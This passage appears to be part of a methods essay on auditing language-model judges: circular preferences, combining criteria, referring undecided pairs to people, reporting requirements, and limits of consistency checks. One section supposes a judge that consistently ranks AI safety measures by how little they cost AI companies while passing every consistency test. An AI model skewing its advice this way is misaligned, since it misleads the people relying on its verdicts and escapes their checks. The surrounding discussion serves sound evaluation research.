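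*Back to Blackwell* (2026) tested this kind of split on a model that used checklists to compare answers to 100 prompts. When the model judged each checklist item separately instead of the whole list at once, circles became less common and one answer beat all the others more often. But some circles remained, as did some cases where no answer beat all the others, so each new matrix needs its own check for circles.

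After the question is split, the results still have to be combined, and it is risky to leave this to the judge. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to call the pair undetermined if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to count which answer won on more criteria. With reasoning off, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In all 577 cases where the model chose the same answer after the two were swapped, that answer was better on more criteria.

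This matters because a judge with clear views on severity, urgency and cost can still end up with circular preferences if it counts criteria. Reasoning cut the violations to 2 in 9,720 judgements in the models that Pan and colleagues tested with it. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that nobody has stated. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol didn't state the one it was relying on.

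Pan and colleagues recommend deciding which weightings of the criteria are acceptable and naming a winner only if the same option wins under all of them. Suppose the people responsible agree only that preventing deaths should have at least half the weight, with speed getting the rest. Interpretability scores 2 points higher than evaluations on deaths prevented and 1 point lower on speed. It wins by half a point at equal weights and by more if deaths count for more, so it beats evaluations across the whole agreed range. Security scores 2 points lower than interpretability on deaths prevented and 3 points higher on speed, so security wins at equal weights, but interpretability wins once deaths have more than 60% of the weight. The agreed range doesn't settle this second comparison, and someone has to narrow the range openly.

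Narrowing the range settles more pairs, but the additional verdicts are less reliable. In one dataset of human ratings, Pan and colleagues found that adding partial trade-offs decided another 2.5% of comparisons. These new verdicts differed from the rater's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts where one option was at least as good on every criterion.

### Referring the choice to people

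Pan and colleagues suggest that human reviewers start with the undecided pairs. Other systems also have the judge withhold some verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual question searches the web and tries again, then flags the question for a person if it is still unsure. *SCOPE* (2026) lets the user set an acceptable error rate for pairwise verdicts and accepts only as many verdicts as that rate allows.

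An error rate makes sense only when there are known right answers, and safety priorities have no answer key. A simpler rule is to refer any pair that affects the decision and either belongs to a confirmed circle or has a ranking that reverses when the order changes. In the invented audit, that is at most four pairs out of ten. The people deciding should see the counts for each pair as well as the weights, because the weights alone don't show the circle.

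### What to report

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions that anyone using a language model as a judge should answer. Many of them concern the purpose of the evaluation and who might be harmed if it is wrong. To let another person repeat a consistency check, a report needs at least:

- the options with their definitions, the criterion, and every prompt in full, including paraphrases and both orders;
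- the exact model version that the provider's system returned, the dates of the calls, the temperature, and whether reasoning was on;
- every raw reply, including refusals, retries and replies that the program couldn't read;
- the wins for each pair in each order, not just the totals;
- the rules for turning replies into a matrix, especially for ties, reversals and missing answers;
- the reversal rate, the number of circles and which options they involve, ζ, the consistency ratio and the random index behind it;
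- the ratio before any revision or repair, and the number of attempts;
- the number of circles tested, the correction used, and which tests the tester planned before seeing the answers;
- the code, and a log of any changes made along the way.

Some recent projects publish nearly all of this. *JudgeSense* (2026) released 31,194 records of individual calls, along with its plan for handling multiple tests and that plan's revision history. *JudgeArena* (2026) stores a digital fingerprint of each prompt template, so anyone can easily check whether two runs used identical wording.

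Even with a complete report, others may not be able to get the same answers. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* notes that some reveal little about which version is running. The raw replies are probably the most valuable item on the list, because another person can use them to recount the circles and recalculate the ratio even if the model is gone. Running the same test on a downloadable model as well would give others a test they can repeat exactly.

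### Why a pass doesn't make the priorities right

A judge could pass every test in the audit and still give bad advice about preventing deaths. For example, it could rank safety measures by how little they would cost AI companies, regardless of the question. Its answers could be the same in both orders and on every run, with no circular preferences and a consistency ratio close to 0. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

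Swapping the options exposes position bias, but it would not reveal a preference for cheap measures, which depends on what the options are rather than where they appear. Detecting that bias requires evidence from outside the judge's own answers. Ford and colleagues recommend comparing a model's preferences with people's where possible. A good record on another task is a poor substitute for that comparison. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth for agreement with the labels on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

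The measure of agreement also matters. On the first of those benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's choices 85% of the time, but its Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Chance can't fully explain this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. Even if the judge and people were expected to agree by chance in a third of cases, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77. The 85% figure also excludes the cases that people called ties, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. A tester comparing a judge with people should therefore include ties and correct for chance.

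Which people the tester asks also matters. Pan and colleagues used a dataset in which people rated pairs of answers on several criteria and then chose an overall winner. They tested a simple rule that picked an answer only if it was at least as good as the other on every criterion. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of other raters. Regulators and AI company staff might disagree at least as much about the five safety measures, so a tester who compares a judge with people should report who those people were and how much they agreed with one another.
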